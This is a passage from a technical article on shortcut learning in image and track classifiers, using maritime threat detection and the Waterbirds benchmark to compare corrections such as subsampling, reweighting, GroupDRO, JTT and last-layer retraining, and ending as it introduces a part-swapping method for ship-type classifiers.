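P(illegal | untracked) = P(untracked | illegal) × P(illegal) / P(untracked)

The first term on the right can't exceed 1, and P(untracked) is between 0.72 and 0.76 for industrial fishing vessels. Even if every illegal vessel were untracked, knowing that a fishing vessel is untracked would multiply the probability that it is fishing illegally by at most 1.4. That limit is based on a worldwide average. In waters where 95 per cent of fishing vessels appear on AIS, the limit would be 20, and a missing AIS signal could be a good reason to send a patrol.

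ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* (2024) notes that some vessels don't broadcast because the law doesn't require them to. Others do broadcast, but satellites receive their signals poorly or a government restricts the data from receivers on land. *BATMAN* (2023), which describes a system for pairing satellite photographs with AIS records, adds that a cargo ship may switch off its transponder in waters known for piracy, so a silent ship may be a potential victim.

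*BATMAN* checks whether the law at a vessel's location requires it to transmit. The program stores the answer in the vessel's record, which goes to the network that classifies the vessel's behaviour. This is better than treating all silent vessels alike, though the program still needs enough information about the vessel to apply the right rule.

### Staged attacks

Real footage of hostile boats is scarce, so a navy may stage its own. In October 2023 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research body, ran a trial on the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. According to The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Trains AI to Detect Hostile Small Craft* (2023), 13 vessels and 130 people spent five days carrying out close formations, attack runs, convoys and beach landings. More than 50 cameras and other sensors recorded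 them along an 18-mile course. Dstl wanted a system that could distinguish groups of small craft moving at random, like civilian powerboats, from those under coordinated control.

If both classes consist of small craft, this task has an advantage over the invented pirate classifier because a model can't separate them by size. The crews also imitated a poorly trained force, which should make it harder for a model to learn to associate tidy formations with hostility.

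However, the article doesn't describe any staged civilian traffic. If the benign examples came from other recordings, several features could correlate with the "hostile" label for reasons unrelated to intent. The table lists some that are possible under this design. It is unknown whether any of them affected a trained model.

| Feature | How it could become tied to "hostile" | How to break the tie |
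|---|---|---|
| Boat model | The same 13 boats appear in all the hostile footage | Film those boats on ordinary trips |
| Place | Hostile footage shows the Solent and benign footage shows other waters | Film civilian boats on the same course |
| Weather | Winds reached 40 knots on two of the five days, when few leisure boats would go out | Compare the classes within each level of wind and sea state |
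| Crew | Service personnel may steer, sit and dress alike | Let civilians play attackers and service crews play fishermen |
| Sensor | The trial's own cameras recorded only the hostile class | Record both classes with the same cameras |

Dstl's partners recorded weather, sea state and sensor positions along with the footage, so they could check for some of these links. Fifty cameras can produce millions of frames, but with only 13 boats filmed over five days, the number of frames would be a poor guide to the variety in the data. If developers split the frames at random between the training and test sets, the same boats would appear in both, and a model that recognised the boats would score well. Nielsen avoided the equivalent problem with AIS tracks by keeping all of a ship's journeys in the same set. For the Solent footage, a fair test would hold out whole boats and whole days, and preferably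 use another stretch of coast.

Coordination also does not distinguish an attack from ordinary activity at sea. Boats move together in yacht races, sailing lessons and fishing fleets, and the Solent is one of the busiest yachting areas in Britain. A system that recognised coordinated movement perfectly could still raise a false alarm at a regatta.

### Simulated tracks

Researchers can also address the shortage of attacks by simulating them. *Evaluating Neural Networks for Early Maritime Threat Detection* uses 300 computer-generated tracks, 100 for each of three behaviours. In every run, boat U starts at the centre of a square grid. Its target, boat V, starts at a random point and moves steadily east. In a "random walk", which represents innocent traffic, boat U changes direction at random among north, south, east and west. In "chasing", it heads straight for the target. In "following", it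 stays behind the target while switching between zigzags, pursuit and random movement. A run ends when U catches V or leaves the grid, or after 6,000 time steps.

The researchers trained four types of neural network on the tracks and held back 15 of each kind of track for testing. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, reached 100 per cent accuracy once it had half of the track. For short tracks, the paper reports accuracies from 80 to 93 per cent, which vary by network and between passages of the paper.

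They then rotated each track by its own angle, in both the training and the test data, and trained the networks again. Rotation changes neither the boat's behaviour nor the distances it covers, but the LSTM's accuracy barely reached 70 per cent. A plain fully connected network did much better, with 90 to 100 per cent on longer tracks. The paper offers two explanations for the drop. The first, that rotation alters the distances between points, is geometrically wrong. The second is more plausible: the networks had learned to rely on features such as the common starting point being in a fixed place. In the unrotated data, every track began at the same coordinates and every target travelled east, so compass direction and position could both help identify the class, which they would not do in real traffic.

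Even with rotation, the networks receive only the coordinates of boat U. Chasing and following are relations between two boats, so the networks have to infer pursuit from the shape of one track. In the simulated data, a straight track suggests a chase because the innocent boats wander at random. But real ferries and fishing boats heading home also travel in straight lines. A network that learned to treat straight tracks as hostile could do well on the simulated data and then flag these boats.

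The test set is also small. Even if a network classified all 15 innocent test tracks correctly, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). On the invented coast, that rate would produce about 18,000 false alarms.

Classifying behaviour avoids the size shortcut in the simulation, where every boat is a point with no size. In real tracks, size affects how fast a vessel can go and how tightly it can turn, so a classifier could infer size from movement. Nielsen's classifier, which was meant to learn from movement, shows how easily this might happen. It used 31 features of each journey to sort ships into five ordinary types, and the best version was right about 92 per cent of the time. The most important feature was the position of the bridge relative to the ship's length. Top speed was also important, while route length mattered little. (Importance here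 means how much a feature helped to sort the training data, which doesn't directly measure how much the classifier relies on it.) Leaving out the hull measurements would remove the most obvious clue to size, but top speed would remain. The movement check on real traffic in the previous section flagged recreational craft at more than twice the average rate, which suggests that small boats can still receive most of the false alarms.

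### What the data leave out about people

Maritime data often include little about the people aboard boats. For *Trouble at Sea*, Hancock, Hui and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten practitioners in the summer of 2023 who investigate abuses such as forced labour on fishing vessels and the pushing back of migrant boats. They included researchers, campaigners, technologists and a journalist. Ten people, all from organisations based in richer countries, can't represent the whole field, but several of their complaints bear directly on threat labels.

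One participant warned that AIS misses small vessels, particularly in developing countries. Another had tried to build a risk-assessment tool from quantitative data, but the data were incomplete, so the tool gave "default high risk for practically everything". Missing information had the same effect as evidence of danger, much like a rule that treats a missing AIS signal as suspicious. The team had to switch to written descriptions to make the tool informative.

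Participants also described a bias towards investigating known trouble spots such as Thailand and Indonesia, with less attention given to abuses in the North Sea cod fleet. If threat labels came from such investigations, a classifier could learn the region instead of the behaviour, and areas that nobody had examined would look safe. Practitioners also said that without human expertise it is hard to tell fishing from maintenance or a medical emergency.

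Hancock and colleagues conclude that collecting ever larger datasets through remote monitoring is not the best way forward, and recommend working more closely with the communities concerned. Part of their objection is ethical, since people at sea may not have agreed to the collection and the same data can help border forces target migrants. There is also a practical reason when training a classifier, because satellite data doesn't show who owns an unregistered skiff. The people who can confirm that it belongs to a local fisherman are usually ashore in the same village.

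### A data audit

Developers can look for these skews before training by counting the images in each class by vessel size, sensor, region and label source, both separately and in combination. Some datasets already record the information needed. The xView3 labels, as *FAD-SAR* lists them, include each object's position, length, distance from the coast, source of record and confidence level.

Suppose the navy audits its 2,000 invented pictures and finds the following.

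| | Patrol camera, label from a boarding report | Shore camera, label from AIS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate, small** | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| **Pirate, large** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Benign, small** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Benign, large** | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The totals show a shortage of benign small boats, but the middle columns show a stronger shortcut than size. The rule "patrol camera means pirate" gets 97 per cent of the pictures right, compared with 92.5 per cent for size. A model could learn this rule from the height of the camera above the water or the grain of the image.

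To match the 4-to-1 ratio on the coast, the navy would need 3,600 pictures of benign small boats instead of 100. If boarding gear is visible on 1 per cent of the new boats, as before, the best rule based on size and gear would be to flag any boat with visible gear. This rule classifies 99 per cent of benign small boats correctly, whereas the old model flagged every small boat and so got none of them right. About 480 extra pictures would be enough for the model to classify small boats without visible gear as benign, but it would still overestimate how likely they are to be pirates. With either number of pictures, the model would miss the 60 per cent of pirates whose gear isn't visible.

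The source of the 3,500 new pictures matters as much as their number. Shore cameras would be the cheapest source. But if the navy took all the pictures from them, a classifier that labelled every vessel in patrol footage a pirate and every other vessel benign would be right on 98.9 per cent of the enlarged collection, so the correction for size would strengthen the camera shortcut. If the new pictures came from patrol cameras instead, benign vessels would be more than three times as common as pirates in patrol footage, and the camera alone could no longer identify a pirate. The navy would also have to spread the new pictures across the same regions, seasons and weather as its pirate pictures.

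AIS data can't be used to label most of these boats. Harbour offices, fishing cooperatives and patrol crews who know the local fleet could label them, with the owners' consent. If nobody knows what a boat was doing, the accurate label is "unknown". Labelling it "empty sea" would exclude it from the audit, and labelling it "suspicious" would reintroduce the original skew.

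## Waterbirds: a planted shortcut and the methods that correct it

If the navy cannot collect 3,500 more pictures of small boats, it will have to correct the classifier with the pictures it has. Researchers have compared ways of doing this on several datasets. One of the most widely used is Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues planted a shortcut in 2019.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs, which comes with an outline of every bird, and pasted onto photographs of other places. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

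| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

(Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print these counts with both the bird labels and the background labels swapped.)

The rule "water means waterbird" gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95 per cent. Dharmasiri and colleagues calculate a skew of 3.67 for Waterbirds, while their measure gave 1.9 for the invented cows on grass. The Waterbirds figure is higher because water backgrounds are rare in the collection as a whole.

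In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so there are enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, so the average reflects accuracy on data as skewed as the training data.

They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on other photographs. After standard training, it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. A model that used only the background would have scored zero in its worst group, so this one must have used the bird to some extent. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar model's accuracy by group. That model was right on 99.3 per cent of landbirds on land and 96.3 per cent of waterbirds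 on water, but on only 73.3 per cent of landbirds on water and 72.6 per cent of waterbirds on land.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest correction is *subsampling*, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 pictures in each group, or 224 of the 4,795. Each background then has as many landbirds as waterbirds, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird, and a classifier can be trained on the remaining pictures in the standard way.

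*Reweighting* keeps all the pictures but makes those in small groups count for more. The training algorithm minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ w_g(i) · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where g(i) is the group of picture i, and the weight w_g is n divided by the number of pictures in group g. A waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. In practice, developers often get the same effect by drawing pictures from each group equally often. Both methods need a group label for every training picture.

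Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting after trying 50 combinations of settings for each method. Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 per cent and reweighting 87.6 per cent, while standard training, tuned equally carefully, reached 85.5 per cent. Subsampling discarded 95 per cent of the data without lowering worst-group accuracy, and it made training faster.

Reweighting and subsampling have different effects on a network large enough to fit every training picture. Once the loss on a picture is close to zero, multiplying it by 62 hardly changes the total. For linear models whose classes are fully separable, unrestrained training provably ends at the same boundary for any positive weights. Subsampling removes pictures, so it can still change the boundary. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports experiments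 in which making the networks larger increased worst-group error under reweighting but reduced it under subsampling.

Reweighting therefore needs *regularisation*, measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Two common ones are a penalty on large parameters and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect. When Idrissi and colleagues weakened the regularisation, reweighting lost an average of 12 points of worst-group accuracy over four datasets, while subsampling lost 1.5.

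Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted models on Waterbirds stopped after three passes through the data. If each pass draws 4,795 pictures, equally from the four groups, then three passes include each waterbird on land about 64 times and leave out about a third of the landbirds on land. They point out that reweighting with early stopping is, to that extent, a form of subsampling.

### GroupDRO

Reweighting sets the weights from the group sizes, although a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) adjusts the weights during training, according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Its objective is

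min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. Training looks for the parameters that make the worst group's loss as small as possible. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this as

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

where the weights q_g are not negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm did this at every step, which made training unstable, so theirs shifts the weight gradually. In simplified form, each step does the following:

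1. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η_q · L_g), where η_q is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move θ a little in the direction that reduces the weighted loss Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ).

Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is 2.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups. After one step, the weight on waterbirds on land is 0.289. If the losses stayed the same, the weight would reach 0.71 after ten steps. As the model improves on that group, the group's loss falls and its weight stops growing.

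GroupDRO needs regularisation for the same reason as reweighting. A network that fits every training picture has a loss near zero in all four groups, so even the largest loss leaves nothing to improve. With default settings, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for standard training, but on the celebrity faces both methods scored 41.1 per cent. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on large parameters by a factor of 10,000, GroupDRO's accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6 per cent. Stopping training after a single pass through the data gave 86.0 per cent.

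In standard training, the same measures greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, to 21.3 per cent with the strong penalty and 6.7 per cent with early stopping. A network restrained in this way can't memorise the exceptions, so it gets some pictures wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those pictures are in the rare groups.

Even with a strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. Setting C to 2 worked best on validation pictures, and adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose to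 90.5 per cent, and to 91.4 per cent with a wider search of settings. Average accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent for standard training under the same search.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for the exceptions by using the mistakes of a first model:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early, while it still makes mistakes on the training pictures.
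2. Collect the training pictures that it gets wrong. They form the error set.
3. Train a second model on all the pictures, with each picture in the error set repeated λ times.

The method assumes that an early-stopped model has learned the shortcut and little else, so most of its mistakes will be on images where the shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, where the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5 per cent). Waterbirds on land made up 19.1 per cent of the error set, compared with 1.2 per cent of the training data. The final model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7 per cent, up from 72.6 per cent.

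Part of this gain came from another imbalance, since waterbirds make up only 23 per cent of the training set. Waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut, were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7 per cent. JTT gives more weight to the examples the first model misclassifies, which here included images from the rarer class.

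JTT still needs some group labels for choosing λ, the stopping point and other settings. Developers choose these by comparing models on a *validation set*, a collection of pictures held back for this purpose. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, JTT scored 86.7 per cent. When they chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy, which requires no group labels, it scored 62.5 per cent. JTT did as well with only 119 labelled validation pictures as with the full set, but with about 60 its score fell to 76.0 per cent.

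### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far train a whole network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed, trains one in the standard way and then replaces only its last layer. In most image classifiers, the earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of numbers h(x), called features, and the last layer adds them up with weights:

s = w · h(x) + b

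DFR freezes the earlier layers and refits w and b on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. *SAGE* (2026), which compares published methods, lists DFR with a worst-group accuracy of 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and an average accuracy of 93.3 per cent. DFR used group labels only on validation pictures.

This result shows that the network had learned the right feature in standard training but had given it too little weight compared with the background, much as the invented pirate model gave size more weight than gear. If the earlier layers had recorded only the background, no choice of w could have told a waterbird from a landbird on the same background, so h(x) must already have contained information about the bird in a form that a weighted sum could use.

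Two facts limit this conclusion. The networks had been trained on a large general collection of photographs before Waterbirds, so the bird features may have come from there. The validation set is also balanced, so by the dataset's proportions it holds more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. DFR could therefore use exceptions that the other methods didn't train on. For ships, retraining the last layer can help only if the earlier layers record a ladder that covers just a few pixels.

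Training the last layer on separate pictures may help in itself, because a network that has memorised its training pictures has little left to learn from them. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the features on one part of the training data and the classifier on another. The method did consistently well against GroupDRO and JTT, and its only extra setting is how to divide the labelled pictures between the two stages.

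Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), published by Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues in 2023, retrains the last layer without group labels. It gives more weight to held-out pictures on which the first model did badly, so it finds exceptions as JTT does and uses them as DFR does. Dharmasiri and colleagues list it among the methods that use a picture's difficulty to identify exceptions to a shortcut. AFR therefore depends on difficult pictures being useful, which is not always the case.

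### How far the scores can be compared

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, with a column for each publication.

| Method | Group labels used | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | Validation | 63.7 | 72.6 | 85.5 | – |
| **Subsampling** | Training and validation | – | – | 89.1 | – |
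| **Reweighting** | Training and validation | 88.0 | – | 87.6 | – |
| **GroupDRO** | Training and validation | 91.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| **Just Train Twice** | Validation | – | 86.7 | 85.6 | – |
| **DFR** | Validation | – | – | – | 92.9 |

Results for standard training range from 63.7 to 85.5 per cent, although all three teams used the same data and the same kind of network. This gap is larger than the gap between any two corrections in the table, so figures from different columns can't be compared fairly. It also affects how much JTT appears to help. JTT gained 14 points over standard training in its developers' comparison, but 0.1 points in that of Idrissi and colleagues.

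Much of the benefit credited to the corrections may therefore come from using group labels to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over four datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for validation than for training. A developer with the budget to label a few hundred pictures should start with the validation set.

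### Balancing the pirate pictures

The invented piracy collection has 950 pictures of small pirate vessels, 50 of large pirate vessels, 100 of small benign vessels and 900 of large benign vessels. Subsampling would keep 50 pictures from each group, or 200 of the 2,000.

In the balanced set, small size agrees with the label "pirate" exactly half the time, so the first training step gives size a weight of zero. Gear still agrees with the label in 69.5 per cent of the pictures. With further training, the model learns the gear rule, as it would with the 3,500 extra pictures. It is now least accurate on pirates, both small and large, and worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 40 per cent, the share of pirates whose gear is visible.

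Average accuracy on the original 2,000 pictures falls from 93.05 to 69.5 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that number would reject the correction.

These figures assume that the 200 pictures are typical of the collection, and a sample that small may not be. Only ten of the benign vessels have visible gear. A random sample of 50 small and 50 large benign vessels has about a 30 per cent chance of including none of the ten, and the model would then treat gear as proof of piracy.

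Reweighting keeps all ten and counts each large pirate 19 times as much as a small one. The weighted collection is about as informative as 500 pictures of equal weight (by the usual formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). But everything the model learns about large pirates still comes from 50 pictures. If most of them show the same two hijacked dhows, the model may learn to recognise their paintwork, and reweighting would reinforce this.

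GroupDRO has the same weakness. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested what happens when the pictures in a small group differ between training and use. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under those conditions, and they propose a version of GroupDRO that also guards against changes within a group.

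Choosing the settings would also be difficult. If the navy held back a random fifth of its pictures for validation, that set would include only ten large pirates, and a mistake on one would change the group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a balanced validation set partly to avoid this problem, and they warn that a skewed one would make tuning noisier.

### Unknown shortcuts and several at once

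Balancing by size works only if somebody suspects that size is the shortcut, but a rough guess can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained GroupDRO on the celebrity faces without labels for who was male. They used a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, including glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct attribute and 37.8 per cent for standard training.

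If nobody suspects a particular shortcut, software has to propose the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans or Group-Distributional non-robustness and how to fix them* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five corrections on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, which also appeared in the validation pictures. Four of the five, including GroupDRO and DFR, need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran those four once with the true labels and once with labels from a tool called SpRAy. For every picture, SpRAy produces an attribution map, which marks the regions that contributed to the model's decision. It then sorts similar maps into clusters.

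SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups, and the validation set had too few exceptions to choose settings reliably. The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds generated pictures with the suspect feature changed and does not need group labels. Bender had earlier proposed CFKD, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence.

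Results on the standard benchmarks are more encouraging. *SAGE* lists a score of 88.7 per cent on Waterbirds for DISC, a method that uses no group labels even for validation. That is about four points below DFR. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in which the background is also the shortcut, DISC scored 73.5 per cent and DFR scored 72.8 per cent.

A second shortcut makes the problem harder. Dharmasiri and colleagues used pictures of city and country cars in which the background, a nearby object or both were correlated with the class. When they trained networks on a random tenth of the pictures, worst-group accuracy was 48.8 per cent with only the object as a shortcut, 32.4 per cent with only the background, and 8.8 per cent with both. When they chose a tenth that balanced the groups as far as possible, the figures rose to 60.0, 76.4 and 64.8 per cent. Balancing can therefore work against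 two shortcuts at once, if someone has labelled both.

The number of groups doubles with every new two-valued feature, and the smallest group shrinks. Of the 8,000 car pictures, the smallest group had 200 with one shortcut and 10 with two. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which promotes CFKD as an alternative, describes this as a basic limit of DFR and similar methods.

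The pirate pictures contain a second shortcut, the type of camera. Among the 200 pictures balanced by size, the rule "patrol camera means pirate" would still be right about 89 per cent of the time, far more often than the gear rule. The camera rule also has the higher worst-group accuracy when groups are defined by class and size, at 60 per cent against 40 for the gear rule. A navy that measured only those four groups would wrongly conclude that the camera shortcut was the better correction.

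The navy couldn't balance by camera either, because it has no pictures of pirates from shore cameras, and an empty group can't be sampled or given more weight. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested this case by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. All but one of the existing methods in the comparison did worse, as its researchers expected, since those methods need at least a few exceptions to learn from. The navy would have to take new pictures or make artificial ones.

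### Pruned training data

Training on a large collection takes a lot of computation, so developers sometimes prune it to a smaller *coreset* meant to give nearly the same accuracy. Many pruning methods score each picture by difficulty, and developers commonly keep the most difficult ones. One such score measures how far a preliminary model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Exceptions to a shortcut tend to be difficult, so one might expect keeping the most difficult pictures to also weaken the shortcut.

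Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with five scores and several policies. These are the worst-group accuracies (%) on Waterbirds for the score just described. The policy in the "balanced" column uses group labels, and the other three do not.

| Share of pictures kept | Random | Easiest | Most difficult | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 44.7 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 89.0 |
| **10%** | 40.5 | 29.1 | 68.5 | 88.6 |
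| **40%** | 58.2 | 30.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| **60%** | 67.3 | 26.5 | 73.2 | 77.6 |

Keeping the easiest pictures removes the exceptions and strengthens the shortcut. Average accuracy does not show this, because it was still 94.8 per cent with the easiest 5 per cent. Keeping the hardest pictures helps when the coreset is fairly large but does not help at 5 per cent, even though the shortcut was weaker in those coresets than in any others the team selected without group labels.

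The balanced coresets get worse as they grow because there are only 56 waterbirds on land. A 5 per cent coreset has about 240 pictures, or 60 per group, so those 56 almost fill their quota. A 60 per cent coreset has 2,877 pictures, most of which have to come from the large groups, so the skew returns.

A coreset with a weaker shortcut does not always produce a more robust model. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of pictures from each group and varied only their difficulty. Choosing the most difficult pictures in each group worked no better than choosing at random, and often worse. *Mind the Tail* (2026) repeated the comparison on Waterbirds and found a worst-group accuracy of 52.2 per cent with difficult pictures and 64.0 per cent with easy ones from the same groups. Difficult pictures include mislabelled and very unusual ones, which can make up much of the training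 data when the coreset is small.

This is a problem for AFR and JTT, which also use difficulty as a sign that a picture is an exception. Liu and colleagues found that replacing the pictures in JTT's error set with others from the same groups lowered accuracy by less than a point. But the set already contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the replacement could change little in that group. In a larger and messier collection, the choice of pictures within each group could matter more.

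The ranking of the policies can also reverse from one dataset to another. Training on the most difficult 40 per cent of the celebrity faces gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.3 per cent, while training on the easiest 40 per cent gave 79.0 per cent. Developers who prune their data need to check accuracy by group afterwards, whichever policy they use.

### An artificial benchmark

Critics can object that Waterbirds is easier than the problem it represents. Its makers planted the shortcut, so they knew what it was. Each picture has one of two kinds of background, the validation set is balanced, and no pasted bird is half hidden in reeds. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether benchmarks like this one represent a real problem, since 224 pictures are enough to do well on it. They suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data.

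The argument for planting the shortcut is that methods can only be compared if everyone knows the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds pictures themselves, so they could put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. With the celebrity faces, they had no way to produce more blond men. Two teams working with harbour photographs might disagree about which feature is the shortcut and which pictures are exceptions, but on Waterbirds both are known.

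This is a good defence of the dataset as a way to compare methods under the same tuning, but the ranking may not hold on other datasets. Idrissi and colleagues also tested the methods on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. GroupDRO reached 78.0 per cent there and subsampling 68.9, although subsampling had been slightly ahead on Waterbirds. They think this is because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so discarding most of the pairs to remove a mild shortcut does more harm than good. A shortcut in ship pictures might resemble either case.

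Worst-group accuracy also counts mistakes and does not directly measure how much a model relies on the background. Because the birds are cut-outs, researchers can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and see whether the model's answer changes. To show that a correction reduces a ship classifier's reliance on a shortcut, they would need to do the same kind of swap with parts of ships.

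## Ship-type classifiers: measuring reliance by swapping parts

In *HullProbe*, a preprint from October, Mohammad and Younis (2026) replaced parts of photographed ships with the same parts of other ships and counted how often a classifier's answer changed. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognises a ship's type from its hull or from its superstructure (everything built above the deck line). The superstructure is usually the better guide. Bulk carriers have deck cranes, container ships have stacked containers and tankers have piping along the deck, while their hulls look much alike.

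### What worst-group accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a correction by worst-group accuracy, but this gives only a range for how much a model relies on a feature. Suppose researchers paste every bird onto both a land and a water background, and a two-class model is right on 65 per cent of the birds over each, so that its worst-group accuracy is 65 per cent. Changing the background might change none of the model's answers, if it gets the same birds wrong both times, or 70 per cent of them, if it gets a different 35 per cent wrong each time.

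The range is narrower when accuracy is high. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment with DFR, which retrains only the last layer. Before retraining, the model correctly classified 96.5 per cent of waterbirds on water and 72.9 per cent of those on land. If the two sets of birds were equally hard, changing the background would change the model's answer for 24 to 31 per cent of them. After retraining, the accuracies were 95.1 and 92.6 per cent, and the same calculation gives 3 to 12 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, so DFR very probably reduced reliance on the background.

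Results on their other dataset, a set of skin photographs, are less reassuring. Nearly half the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases do. DFR raised accuracy on malignant cases without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. Yet attribution maps still highlighted the patch in some pictures, and some units in the network responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

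Because no malignant case had a patch, the team pasted patches onto some of the malignant pictures used for retraining and testing. The retrained model recognised 98.6 per cent of malignant cases with a pasted patch and 85.8 per cent of those without one. It may have learned to recognise the pasting, since only malignant pictures had pasted patches. Anyone who tests a classifier with edited pictures has to rule out this effect.

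A group can also do badly for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that DFR was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image collection. To see how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they trained one model in the standard way and another with reweighting, and calculated

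K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | standard model) ]

K is high when discouraging the shortcut improves accuracy on the worst group. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is a poor measure of how well a method removes a shortcut.

### Six parts and 64 combinations

Mohammad and Younis measure reliance directly, by changing one part of a ship and keeping the rest. Their program works as follows:

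1. One network finds the ship's outline. Another, trained on 1,014 ships whose deck lines a person had marked, divides the outline into hull and superstructure.
2. The program finds the ship's long axis and cuts the ship into three equal lengths. This gives six parts: the forward, middle and aft thirds of the hull and of the superstructure. ("Forward" is simply the left end of the picture, because the program doesn't detect the bow.)
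3. It picks a second ship, the donor, and stretches each of the donor's parts to fit the matching part of the first ship.
4. It replaces the chosen parts, keeps the others pixel for pixel and fills any gaps.

Each of the six parts can come from either ship, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the classifier labels them all. The background, the water and the ship's outline stay the same throughout.

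The *influence* of a part is the probability that switching it changes whether the classifier names the original ship's type correctly:

Inf_p = Pr[ F(z) ≠ F(z with part p switched) ]

Here z is one of the 64 combinations, and F(z) is +1 if the classifier is right and −1 if it is wrong. The probability is an average over all combinations and several donors. The *hull-share* is the hull's portion of the total:

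hull-share = (sum of Inf_p over the three hull parts) / (sum of Inf_p over all six parts)

A classifier that used only the middle of the superstructure would have a hull-share of zero. If a classifier is right only when both the middle hull and the middle superstructure are original, swapping the hull matters only in the half of the combinations where the superstructure is original, and vice versa. Each part therefore has an influence of 0.5, and the hull-share is 50 per cent. A classifier that needs only one of the two parts to be original also has a hull-share of 50 per cent, but it takes two swaps to make it wrong, while one is enough for the classifier that needs both. Mohammad and Younis therefore also report the smallest number of swaps that changes a ship's label.

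### Separating the part from the editing

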